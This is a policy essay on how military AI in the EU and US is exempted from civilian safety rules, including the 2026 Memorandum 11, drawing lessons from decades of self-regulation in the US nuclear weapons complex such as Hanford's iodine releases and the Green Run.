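# Independent Safety Oversight of Military AI: Lessons from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex

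## Who checks the safety of secret government technology

Independent safety oversight means that someone other than the operator of a hazardous activity checks whether it is safe. Most civilian industries have such oversight. Airlines and commercial power reactors, for example, are regulated by government agencies that neither own them nor depend on them to run on time. Governments often exclude military technology from this civilian oversight through national security exemptions, which are clauses that exempt military, defence or intelligence uses from a civilian law or rule. The department that runs the technology is then the only one checking its safety.

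Most military artificial intelligence today is overseen by secretive, mission-driven departments that act as their own safety regulators. The US nuclear weapons complex (the reactors, factories, laboratories and test sites that make and maintain American nuclear weapons) was overseen the same way for four decades, until Congress created an independent advisory body in 1988. Its history is about the closest thing there is to a long trial of this arrangement.

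### Five jobs

Any safety regime involves five jobs: operating the hazardous technology, setting safety standards for it, checking that it meets them, enforcing them, and investigating accidents. These jobs are easier to distinguish in aviation than in nuclear weapons production.

American airlines operate passenger jets, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the airlines, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. The FAA sets standards for aircraft, pilots and maintenance, inspects against them, and can fine or ground an airline that falls short. The NTSB was once part of the Department of Transportation, which also houses the FAA, but Congress moved it out in 1974. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress reasoned that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent", since a crash may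 expose faults in the department's own work.

An Army helicopter, like the jet, must obey the air traffic rules that keep aircraft apart, but few of the other rules apply to it. According to the FAA's draft guidance circular *Public Aircraft Operations*, the agency does not impose its certification, maintenance or inspection rules on "public aircraft", a class that includes much routine military flying, and it defers to the armed forces on whether their own flights qualify. So the Army operates the helicopter, sets its airworthiness standards, inspects it and decides what to do when it fails. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, which covers transport, the NTSB investigates any crash that involves a civil aircraft. When a crash involves only military aircraft, the military authorities pass on whatever information they decide would promote air safety.

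Suppose a mechanic finds a cracked rotor part in the week before a deployment. At an airline, the FAA can ground the fleet, and it isn't responsible for keeping the airline on schedule. In the Army, officers who disagree about whether to ground the helicopters report to the same superior. That superior may well ground them, as armed forces do with their own aircraft, but no outside safety agency can force the decision or has a right to the evidence if it goes wrong.

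In January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines flight over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB, which is outside the military, ran the investigation because one of the aircraft was civil. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (NTSB, 2026) blamed failures of airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by both the FAA and the Army. In testimony two weeks later, the NTSB (2026) included a lack of proactive data sharing among those failures. If the Black Hawk had hit another Black Hawk instead, the military would have chosen which lessons to share. The findings also show that having an outside regulator does not guarantee safety, since the NTSB faulted the FAA, a regulator with full legal powers, as well as the Army.

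### What a reviewer can compel

Under self-regulation, the organisation that runs a hazardous activity also sets and enforces its safety rules. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which has owned the nuclear weapons complex since 1977, has its own rule-writers and inspectors, and an enforcement office that can fine its contractors. *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), mapped five such roles and found that the department or its contractors filled all of them. When the department's inspectors and the office running a site could not agree on a fix, the dispute could go up to the Secretary of Energy or the deputy, which means that an internal reviewer can enforce only what the head of the organisation is willing to back.

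At Los Alamos National Laboratory, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, a contractor found that a fire door leading to a room full of nuclear material was unsafe. DOE policy lets a facility keep running outside its approved safety analysis for a limited time if it takes precautions, so the contractor emptied the room until a new door was installed. Self-regulation worked in this case, but GAO found that about a third of DOE's 205 high-hazard nuclear facilities did not fully conform with the department's guidance on how long such temporary measures may last. It also found that the department's one independent safety office had no part in reviewing decisions about these measures.

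DOE defended this arrangement by saying that the offices that ran the sites already had primary responsibility for safety, and that a second set of reviewers would be expensive and redundant. GAO replied that those offices were also responsible for the weapons, research and cleanup missions, and so had a conflict of interest whenever safety interfered with that work. GAO also found that 31 of the 205 facilities lacked a safety analysis that met requirements dating from 2001, and that the independent office did not know this, which makes DOE's redundancy complaint look weaker.

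Advisory oversight is review by an independent body that can investigate, publish and demand answers but cannot compel or forbid an action. The NTSB, for example, cannot make anyone adopt its recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, a 2016 briefing for Congress, but federal transport agencies must reply to each one within 90 days and explain any refusal. By the NTSB's own count, recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 12,700 recommendations it has closed. That is a good rate for an advisory body, but the NTSB has help from the FAA and other regulators, which can turn its recommendations into binding rules.

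The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (the Board) is the advisory body for the weapons complex. The Secretary of Energy must answer the Board's recommendations in writing, but the Board cannot make rules or impose penalties, and no other federal agency independently oversees health and safety at the defence nuclear facilities, according to GAO's September 2025 management review, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*.

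External regulation is review by a separate body with legal power to license operators, issue orders, impose fines or shut facilities down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission holds that power over commercial reactors and virtually all federal nuclear facilities outside DOE, which is why GAO called DOE "unusual among federal agencies". An operator can argue with an external regulator or sue it, but it cannot acknowledge an order and then carry on as before, as it could with advice.

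An overseer's independence is different from its power, though people often confuse the two. DOE's internal safety office could fine contractors, but it worked for the same Secretary as the people running the plants. The NTSB answers to no operator but cannot ground aircraft. In 1987, while Congress was considering a nuclear oversight bill, GAO's *Key Elements of Effective Independent Oversight of DOE's Nuclear Facilities* called for both qualities. It argued that an overseer should be independent and technically expert, publish its findings, and have "clear authority to force DOE to comply". The Board that Congress created the next year does not have that authority.

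### What counts as safety

Safety here means freedom from unintended harm, whether it comes from a system failure, misuse by operators, or testing too limited to catch the problem in advance. A missile that hits the wrong building because targeting software confused two sets of coordinates is a safety failure, and so is a warhead that leaks in storage. Destroying the building the crew aimed at is not a safety failure, whatever one thinks of the war, because weapons are meant to do harm.

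The safety of a military technology is a separate question from whether a war, or a particular use of force within it, is lawful, but a 2026 dispute shows how easily the two are confused. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, wanted contract terms that would keep its models out of certain uses associated with mass surveillance of US citizens or with fully autonomous lethal weapons. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025) refused. It argued that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That phrase defines which uses are permitted, but a model used for a lawful purpose can still misread a satellite image, and the phrase sets no limit on how often it may do so before someone has to switch it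 off. Anthropic's term on autonomous weapons partly concerns safety, since one reason to keep a model from controlling weapons is that it may be wrong.

Security is protection against people who mean harm, such as thieves, spies and saboteurs. Aviation law clearly separates security from safety. If the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chairman, finds reasonable signs that a crash was an intentional criminal act, the NTSB hands the lead in the investigation to the FBI. In practice, security constantly interferes with safety, mostly through secrecy. GAO found in 2008 that the public generally could not read DOE's internal inspection reports on its high-hazard nuclear sites, partly because of fears of an attack. Withholding the reports may have been sensible, but it also kept the inspectors' findings from the people who lived near the sites.

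### The nuclear weapons complex

The complex grew out of the wartime project to build the first atomic bombs. It now has about 100 defence nuclear facilities at ten active sites, by GAO's 2025 count, including Los Alamos, the Hanford Site in Washington State, the Pantex Plant in Texas, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and the Y-12 complex in Tennessee. Workers there handle plutonium, radioactive waste and the explosives used in nuclear weapons. DOE owns the sites and contractors run them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of DOE, manages the weapons programme, and another DOE office cleans up the waste. Serious accidents are unlikely but could be very harmful, and DOE ranks its high-hazard facilities by how far the radiological consequences could reach: past the site boundary, across the site, or only around the building itself. The mission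 statement on the DNFSB's *Our Mission and History* page describes the Secretary of Energy as "operator and regulator" of the defence facilities, which means that DOE regulates itself.

### Military AI in 2026

Military AI has no clear boundary. It includes many kinds of software, some closely involved in killing but much of it far removed from it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) puts the Pentagon's AI-related budget request for fiscal year 2027 at $58.5 billion.

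Decision-support systems propose or rank options, such as targets, for a human to approve. The best known is the government-owned Maven Smart System, developed by Palantir. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and officials credit it with helping to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. A senior official said it had over 100,000 users in September, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the conference where that official spoke, Cameron Stanley, who heads the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for AI adoption and policy at the Pentagon, said that Maven had helped the military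 strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. These figures come from officials who are promoting the system, and they measure speed and volume, not how many of the targets were the right ones. Developers want to go even faster. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on a tool built from AI agents, which are programs that carry out chains of tasks by themselves.

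Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input once a person has activated it. The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which includes requirements on reliability, human oversight and operational testing (tests with real users in realistic conditions).

General-purpose language models, the technology behind commercial chatbots, arrived on secret networks in large numbers in 2026. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that one of the two network levels in the deals handles information up to secret, and that it was not clear how the military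 would use the new tools. On the unclassified side, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, had reached that level of weekly use by September. It is hard to tell from user counts what people do with the platform. The Pentagon boasted of hundreds of thousands of agents on it, but one official complained to Vincent of being unable to build any.

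The Congressional Research Service also lists back-office software that predicts when equipment will break, matches personnel to jobs and helps with logistics. In October the Pentagon announced a pilot that will use AI to manage its handling of classified information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). A mistake in such a tool will usually waste money or time, although a bad maintenance forecast can cause an aircraft to crash.

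The categories also overlap. Maven uses language models similar to those a clerk uses to tidy up a memo. Vincent quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, comparing how Maven's users liked ChatGPT, Grok and Anthropic's model. A safety reviewer who looked only at systems labeled as weapons would miss much of this.

### The question for AI

How much the nuclear record on self-regulation applies to AI depends largely on why things went wrong in the weapons complex. If the cause was a department judging its own work under pressure to produce, the Pentagon has the same problem. So does the CDAO on a smaller scale, since it both promotes the use of AI and writes policy for it. If the cause was something peculiar to plutonium and ageing reactors, the record is less relevant to software. Military AI also changes faster than nuclear facilities do. A plutonium building stands for decades,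 while the Pentagon replaced the Anthropic models inside Maven within months of falling out with the company.

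## How military AI is exempted from civilian safety rules

When the Pentagon took Anthropic's models out of Maven, no outside regulator had to approve the replacements. Europe and the United States both exempt military AI from their safety rules for civilian AI, but the European exemption depends on what an AI system is for, while the American one depends on which computer system the AI is part of. A product built only for war is exempt in both places, so the difference matters mainly for technology with both civilian and military customers, such as the commercial language models now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

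### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify suspects for the police or screen job applicants. Article 2(3) exempts AI sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou notes in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the exemption covers private bodies as well as public ones. It therefore applies to a company that builds targeting software as well as to the army that buys it.

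"Exclusively" refers to purpose and has nothing to do with design. An ordinary program for recognising lorries can qualify if its maker sells it only to armies, and a purpose-built military system stops qualifying when somebody puts it to civilian use. The details are in the EU AI Act's *Recital 24*. (Recitals are the preamble to an EU law. Courts use them to interpret its articles, but they do not create duties by themselves.)

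If an army lends its drone-surveillance software to a flood-rescue service, even for a week, the software comes under the Act. The rescue service must then make sure that the software complies, unless it already does. That could be hard, because the developers had no legal reason to keep civilian safety records and the rescue service probably can't reconstruct them.

A company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes must make it comply with the Act, but the Act does not cover the military use. The same is true when an army buys a civilian product and adapts it. So the Act can cover a bank's use of a commercial language model but not a general staff's use of the same model.

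It is harder to separate national security, which is exempt, from public security, which includes ordinary policing and is not exempt. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment on communications data, the EU's Court of Justice described national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. It distinguished these from the general and permanent risk of disorder or serious crime. Vogiatzoglou objects that a developer cannot apply this test when putting a product on the market, because nobody knows yet which threats customers will use the product against.

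The Court also held that the national security exception in EU law covers only what governments do by themselves. When a state imposes duties on private companies in an area that EU law touches, EU law applies. Article 2(3) does not make that distinction, and Vogiatzoglou argues that it may therefore conflict with case law that ranks above the Act. Until a case reaches the Court, the European Commission and national authorities decide how strictly to read the exemption, and they may well disagree.

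### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has its own AI treaty, the Framework Convention. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. States also need not apply the convention to national security work, on the understanding that they still respect international law, including human rights law.

Vogiatzoglou finds this exclusion hard to justify, because the Council's founding rights treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, has no such exclusion for national security. States that belong to it remain liable if their AI violates someone's rights. This liability does constrain them, but mostly after the harm, when a victim knows what happened and can bring a case. Someone wrongly flagged by an intelligence agency's software may never find out.

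### National security systems in the United States

The American exemption is in the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rules for the federal government's own use of AI. The current version, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety.

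Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. A reviewer from the agency who did not help develop the system checks the assessment for gaps, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then keep monitoring the system and stop using it if it cannot meet the minimum practices. The agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement but must give written reasons, and the agency must publish a summary of them where the law allows.

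These rules do not cover AI that is a component of a "national security system". Title 44 of the U.S. Code defines the term to include government computer systems for intelligence, code-breaking, military command and weapons, and others that are critical to military or intelligence missions or that handle classified information. Routine payroll, logistics and personnel systems do not count as mission-critical. The Pentagon therefore has to follow M-25-21 when it uses AI on an ordinary network to screen job applicants, but not when it uses the same model to assess possible targets.

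M-25-21 lists uses of AI that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including "kinetic or non-kinetic measures for attack" that could seriously injure people. But software in a weapon is by definition part of a national security system, which the memo exempts, so this entry covers almost no military weapons.

There are also several smaller exemptions. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the high-impact practices even on their ordinary systems. Neither they nor the Pentagon have to publish the annual inventory of AI uses that other agencies publish, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also exempts them from certifying their use of everyday commercial AI products. The companion memo on buying AI has the same exemption for national security systems, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement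 by Federal Agencies*. M-25-21's definition of an agency also excludes government-owned laboratories that contractors run for national defence research, a description that fits Los Alamos.

For national security systems, a footnote in the civilian rule, M-25-21, refers agencies to policies that the Pentagon and the intelligence community wrote for themselves. One is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

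### The 2024 framework

For a while, the White House had a parallel set of rules for the excluded systems. President Biden signed a national security memorandum on 24 October 2024. *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in the AI policy archive AGORA, summarises it as a directive on safe AI development and the use of AI for national security. The detailed rules were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Every federal use of AI was meant to fall under either the civilian memo or the framework.

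The framework banned some uses of AI. For example, agencies could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates.

High-impact uses had to go through much the same steps as in civilian agencies. An agency had to weigh the benefits against the risks, document how the system might fail, and test it in a realistic setting. If the tests did not show that the system would work as intended, the agency was not supposed to use it. Agencies also had to send the president's national security adviser a yearly inventory of high-impact uses, document AI incidents, and publish the number of waivers they had granted.

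The framework did not clearly cover target-selection software. It left autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, and its list of presumed high-impact uses did not include software that ranks buildings or vehicles for attack. Such software could still meet the general definition of high-impact AI, which included AI used as a principal basis for an action that created significant safety risks, but an agency had to decide that its own tool met the definition.

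Review under the framework also stayed inside each agency. "To the extent practicable", a reviewer not directly involved in a system's development would evaluate it, and the Chief AI Officer could fill that role. The same officer chaired the agency's AI governance board or chose its chair, granted waivers, removed barriers to AI use and promoted the benefits of AI to the agency and the public. GAO had criticised DOE in 2008 for a similar mix of roles. The framework was a fairly demanding form of self-regulation, and its main outside audience was the national security adviser, who works for the same president as the agency heads.

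### Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance" and replaced them with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11. Its first aim is faster adoption of AI, but one paragraph, on assurance, requires national security agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

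Memorandum 11 defines each of these words. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions, and a robust one keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including some it was not intended for. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. Controllability means that someone can monitor what the system does and correct it. The definitions are useful but include no thresholds. The memorandum does not specify how reliable a targeting aid has to be, or who decides that it has fallen short.

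It is also unclear who is responsible for assurance. The memo assigns this duty to the "national security enterprise", which means the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. The memo's next paragraph makes commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but on a strict reading only for obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, reads it more broadly, as making commanders responsible for the appropriate use of AI in general (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

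The assurance paragraph is stricter with suppliers. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The rule on modifications and shutdowns helps prevent a vendor from switching off software during a battle, but it also means that a company that finds a dangerous fault in its own model needs the government's approval before making a major fix.

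Most of the practical detail was left for later documents, with two sets of deadlines:

- **3 September 2026 (90 days).** The Secretary of War had to update Directive 3000.09. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, had to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. A classified annex was due on the same day.
- **3 October 2026 (120 days).** The Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency had to produce a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance. They also had to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI.

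The weapons update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. White House officials review the assurance strategy and the test methods before publication, so this second review is also internal to the executive branch.

The policy on national security systems matters most here because it could restore much of what the 2024 framework required. Under Memorandum 11, it should be as consistent as possible with civilian rules such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate", so protection against AI failure depends on what the drafters consider appropriate. Cybersecurity rules for the same systems are stricter, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* sets requirements that match or exceed the civilian ones.

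Four days after the signing, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new memorandum had no equivalent of the 2024 framework's bans and minimum practices (EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026)). Horowitz saw more continuity than change. They differ mostly because Horowitz focuses on the principles and EPIC on the procedures. Both administrations wanted tested systems and accountable humans, but the specific procedures for officials to follow did not survive.

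### Which duties disappear

The table compares four civilian duties with their nearest equivalents for an American military system. The European column describes the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Act exempts exclusively military systems from all of these duties, though national rules may impose their own.

| Duty | EU civilian system | US civilian agency (M-25-21) | US national security system (Memorandum 11) |
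|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Provider manages risks throughout the system's life | Agency writes an impact assessment before use | General order to test and validate, with no set assessment for each system |
| Outside conformity check | Required for some biometric systems; other providers check themselves | None; the reviewer comes from the same agency | None |
| Incident reporting | Provider reports serious incidents to a national authority | Agency monitors for harm, with no specific duty to report incidents | None |
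| Public registration | Entry in an EU database, with a non-public section for police systems | Yearly public inventory | None |

American civilian agencies also check their own AI, so the US exemption removes less outside review than the European one does. The US exemption mainly removes a fixed minimum procedure and the public's ability to see the results. Memorandum 11 defines "AI incident response" to include responses to technical malfunctions, but never uses the term after defining it. The classified annex may use it.

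Military AI is still subject to the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that cannot distinguish them from fighters. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States has not joined, but it conducts legal reviews under its own policy. These reviews partly address safety, since a weapon too erratic to aim at a military target is unlawful. But a weapon can pass review and fail more often than its users realise, and software that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon requiring review.

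According to Vogiatzoglou, data protection law in Europe also still applies to national security work that relies on personal data from private companies, such as internet providers, or from the police. In the United States, the Constitution and privacy statutes bind the Pentagon regardless of the AI rules.

### One vision model, two buyers

Suppose a European company trains a vision model to find particular people and vehicles in video. It sells the model to a police force, which uses it to search recorded street footage for suspects, and to the same country's army, which uses it on drone footage to suggest targets.

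Because the company sells the model for both civilian and military use, it must meet the Act's high-risk duties, which include managing risks, going through a conformity assessment and registering the system. The army benefits from some of this work, but the company would have assessed the model for searching street footage. The Act does not require anyone to assess how well it works from 3,000 metres at dusk and through dust.

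Suppose the model has a fault and tends to misidentify people carrying long objects. If this leads the police to arrest and injure the wrong man, the company may have to report a serious incident, and the national authority can demand a correction. The army's copy may well get the same fix. But if the army discovers the fault first, when it strikes a surveyor carrying a tripod, the Act does not require anyone to tell the authority or the police.

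The company could avoid the Act for its army contract by making a separate, military-only version, but the army would then lose even this indirect protection. If the army lent that version to the police after a terrorist attack, the police would have to make it comply with the Act, unless the government argued that the search was a matter of national security.

The US Marshals Service, a federal police agency, would have to treat the search for suspects as presumptively high-impact and follow M-25-21. A city police department would not have to, since M-25-21 binds only federal agencies. M-25-21 would also not cover the US Army's use, because the model would be part of a military command system.

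### Arguments over the exemption

The EU's formal reason for exempting military AI is that it lacks the legal competence to regulate it. Recital 24 of the AI Act cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. This is a good argument against EU regulation, although the Court of Justice reads the article more narrowly where private firms are involved. It is not an argument against regulation by member states, and it does not apply in the United States, where the federal government has the authority to regulate its own armed forces.

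Recital 24 also argues that public international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. That is persuasive for questions such as whom an army may attack, where a product-safety law written for recruitment software is a poor guide. But international law offers little guidance on test data, fault reports, or back-office tools such as maintenance forecasts. Forecasting maintenance is much the same engineering problem for a military transport plane as for an airliner.

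A more practical objection is secrecy, since a public register of military AI could show an enemy what an army can detect and where its systems are weak. That is a reason not to publish the register, but a reviewer with the right clearance can still check the systems. The AI Act already makes a similar compromise for the police, who register some systems in a non-public section of the database. Secrecy did not permanently keep civilian rules out of the nuclear weapons complex either, where the courts and Congress eventually ended an exemption from environmental law.

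Another argument for the exemption is speed. Memorandum 11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption while rivals pressed ahead. Delay can lead to deaths if troops use a worse system while they wait for a safer or more accurate one. But both M-25-21 and the 2024 framework let officials waive a requirement that would unacceptably impede critical operations. Unlike a blanket exemption, a waiver leaves a record of who took the risk and why. The strongest objection is that officials in a hurry may find the waiver process too slow, or grant waivers so routinely that the record means little.

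Civil society groups worry more about who gets to invoke the exemption. Critics of the EU clause include the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Center for Democracy and Technology. According to Vogiatzoglou, the fear is that governments will stretch it to cover areas such as border management, since member states have no common definition of national security. She cites the Pegasus scandal, in which governments used spyware while invoking national security, as a bad precedent.

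Vogiatzoglou nevertheless doubts that the exemption will have much practical effect. Security agencies often depend on commercial developers, and a developer that also wants to sell to the police must comply with the civilian rules anyway. Building a second, non-compliant version may not be profitable. This argument seems plausible for a small European supplier but less so for a large defence contractor, whose military sales may well justify a separate version. Complying with the civilian rules also would not address faults that appear only in military use.

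The American arrangement is also weak because a president can change it with a signature. The 2024 framework lasted less than 20 months. Neither that framework nor Memorandum 11 gives anyone rights they can enforce in court. Nguyen wants Congress to put the new memorandum's assurance and accountability rules into law and to fund independent evaluation. Horowitz, who likes much of the text, doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out.

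## What happened when the nuclear weapons complex regulated itself

Congress exempted the nuclear weapons plants from outside safety regulation, and most of the exemption lasted more than four decades. In that time the plants spread radioactive iodine over farms in Washington State, plutonium over land near Denver and uranium dust over part of Ohio. Most residents found out years or decades later.

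### One agency with two jobs

The Army built the first plants during the Second World War and handled safety informally, by passing on what its scientists knew to the companies that ran the sites. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the plants to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Act made weapons the AEC's first priority and told the agency to regulate its own safety, with whatever standards it "may deem necessary or desirable". The Act gave no detail on how to do so, as Priscilla Offenhauer notes in *The First Twenty Years* (2009), a history the Library of Congress prepared for the Board.

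The AEC had good scientific advisers but did not have to follow their advice. In 1948 one panel warned that the AEC's waste disposal methods, which included storage in tanks, would present "the gravest of problems" if they continued for decades. By 1989 the complex had millions of gallons of highly radioactive liquid waste in tanks, awaiting treatment.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors with a licence from the AEC, but the government's own weapons plants did not need one. Since the AEC was also supposed to promote nuclear power, the civilian industry now had a regulator with a conflict of interest too.

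Congress fixed this problem for the civilian industry in 1974, when it abolished the AEC. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, whose committee handled the bill, said it was hard to tell "where the commission ends and the industry begins". The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulation of commercial reactors and had no role in promoting them. A different agency took over both the running of the weapons plants and the responsibility for their safety, and DOE inherited both jobs in 1977.

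### Two sets of rules

In the 1950s, the civilian and weapons sides of the nuclear industry had similar and rather loose safety rules. Experts judged each reactor case by case, and the same advisory committee reviewed both kinds. The rules later diverged, mainly because civilian reactors had to be licensed. An agency that grants or refuses licences in public needs standards it can defend and enough staff to apply them, and it has to let people object. The weapons plants didn't need licences, so their regulator faced none of these demands.

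| | Commercial reactors | Weapons plants |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | Licence, after a safety review | No licence |
| Safety standards | Binding regulations, beginning with rules on reactor sites in 1962 | Internal orders, written into contracts |
| Public involvement | Notice, hearings and appeals to the courts | None |
| Main sanction | Suspending or refusing to renew the licence | Ending the contract of a company the government needed to make weapons |

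According to Offenhauer, the weapons contractors tended to treat safety orders as goals to meet over time.

The most visible difference between military and commercial reactors was the containment building, a strong shell built around a reactor to hold in radioactive material after an accident. When the AEC's advisers first discussed containment in 1947, they accepted that the big military reactors could operate without it because the sites were remote and had filtered ventilation. They later called for containment at commercial plants. The N-Reactor at Hanford, which the AEC built in 1963, still did not have it.

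In 1979 about half the core of a commercial reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, but very little radioactivity escaped. Nobody knew whether an accident at one of the weapons reactors would release as little. In 1987 a National Academies panel found "significant uncertainties" about whether those reactors' filters could limit the release from a major accident.

The NRC responded to the Three Mile Island accident by putting resident inspectors at every licensed site and paying much more attention to how companies trained their operators. DOE commissioned a review of its own reactors. The review reported in 1981 that the department lagged behind the commercial industry on training and had taken only "isolated corrective measures" in response to the accident.

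The civilian regime had its own failings. The Three Mile Island accident happened under the NRC. In 1986 a House subcommittee found that both NRC and DOE officials had told their experts not to discuss Chernobyl with the media. The NRC also asked the subcommittee to keep secret the details of 151 accidents at foreign nuclear facilities.

### Hanford's iodine

Hanford made plutonium by irradiating uranium in reactors and then dissolving it in acid to get the plutonium out. The second step released radioactive iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the simplest precaution is to store the irradiated uranium for a few months before dissolving it. Hanford's operators did not wait long enough in the rush to build the first bombs.

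Between 1944 and 1947 Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a 1990s presidential panel that investigated Cold War radiation releases. Residents later used a figure of about 740,000 curies for 1944 to 1992 in court, according to Archives West's *Roy Haber Hanford Nuclear Reservation Downwinders Case Collection, 1942-1997*. So more than nine-tenths of the iodine escaped in the first few years, largely while the Army was in charge.

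The AEC did much better than the Army. It reviewed safety at Hanford soon after taking over in 1947, and its advisers concluded that wartime risks were no longer appropriate. Longer storage and new filters helped cut daily iodine emissions to about a thousandth of their wartime peak by 1949. Self-regulation succeeded here without pressure from the public, which did not know there was a problem.

Officials tried to keep the public from learning about the contamination. In 1946 a Hanford biologist toured nearby farms posing as a specialist from the Department of Agriculture. He told farmers he was testing a device for measuring their animals' health, but he was checking the animals' thyroids for iodine. In 1954 the site's manager, Herbert Parker, warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to close to fishing. Hanford did not warn the public about contaminated fish until many years later,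 partly because figures on the river could have helped the Soviet Union estimate how much plutonium the site was making, and partly because a warning would have looked bad.

The most notorious release was deliberate. In 1949 the Air Force wanted to learn how to find Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off, and it needed a plume to practise on. On 3 December, Hanford dissolved uranium that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, and ran without the scrubbers that normally removed about 90 percent of the iodine. The experiment became known as the Green Run because uranium cooled so briefly was called "green".

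The weather was wrong for the test, but Jack Healy, a member of Hanford's own radiation safety staff, decided to go ahead. The plume hung over the area for days and contaminated the monitoring equipment. Radioactivity on local plants reached 400 times the level that scientists then considered safe for livestock over the long term. Parker judged the risk to people "negligible", but reported that his safety staff would resist repeating the test. Neither he nor the planners knew that the main danger was milk from cows that had eaten contaminated grass.

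ACHRE estimated that the Green Run released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131. *Source Term Subcommittee*, a later document from the Technical Steering Panel of the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project, put the release at about 9,000 curies, with a plausible range of 3,600 to 14,400. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) gave almost 28,000 curies, but that figure covered all the radioactive material. The National Park Service compares the Green Run with Three Mile Island, which released about 15 curies of iodine. The comparison is fair only for iodine, because Three Mile Island also released a lot of radioactive xenon and similar gases, which do not build up in the body.

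The Green Run stayed secret for 37 years, until 1986, but it accounted for only about 1 percent of the iodine that Hanford released in its worst years. Releases from routine production did far more damage and stayed secret for about as long.

### Fires and leaking drums at Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, northwest of Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. Plutonium metal can catch fire in air, and major fires broke out in the plant's production buildings in September 1957 and May 1969. The 1957 fire spread plutonium beyond the plant, but the public did not learn this until about 1970, after independent scientists found plutonium in the soil outside.

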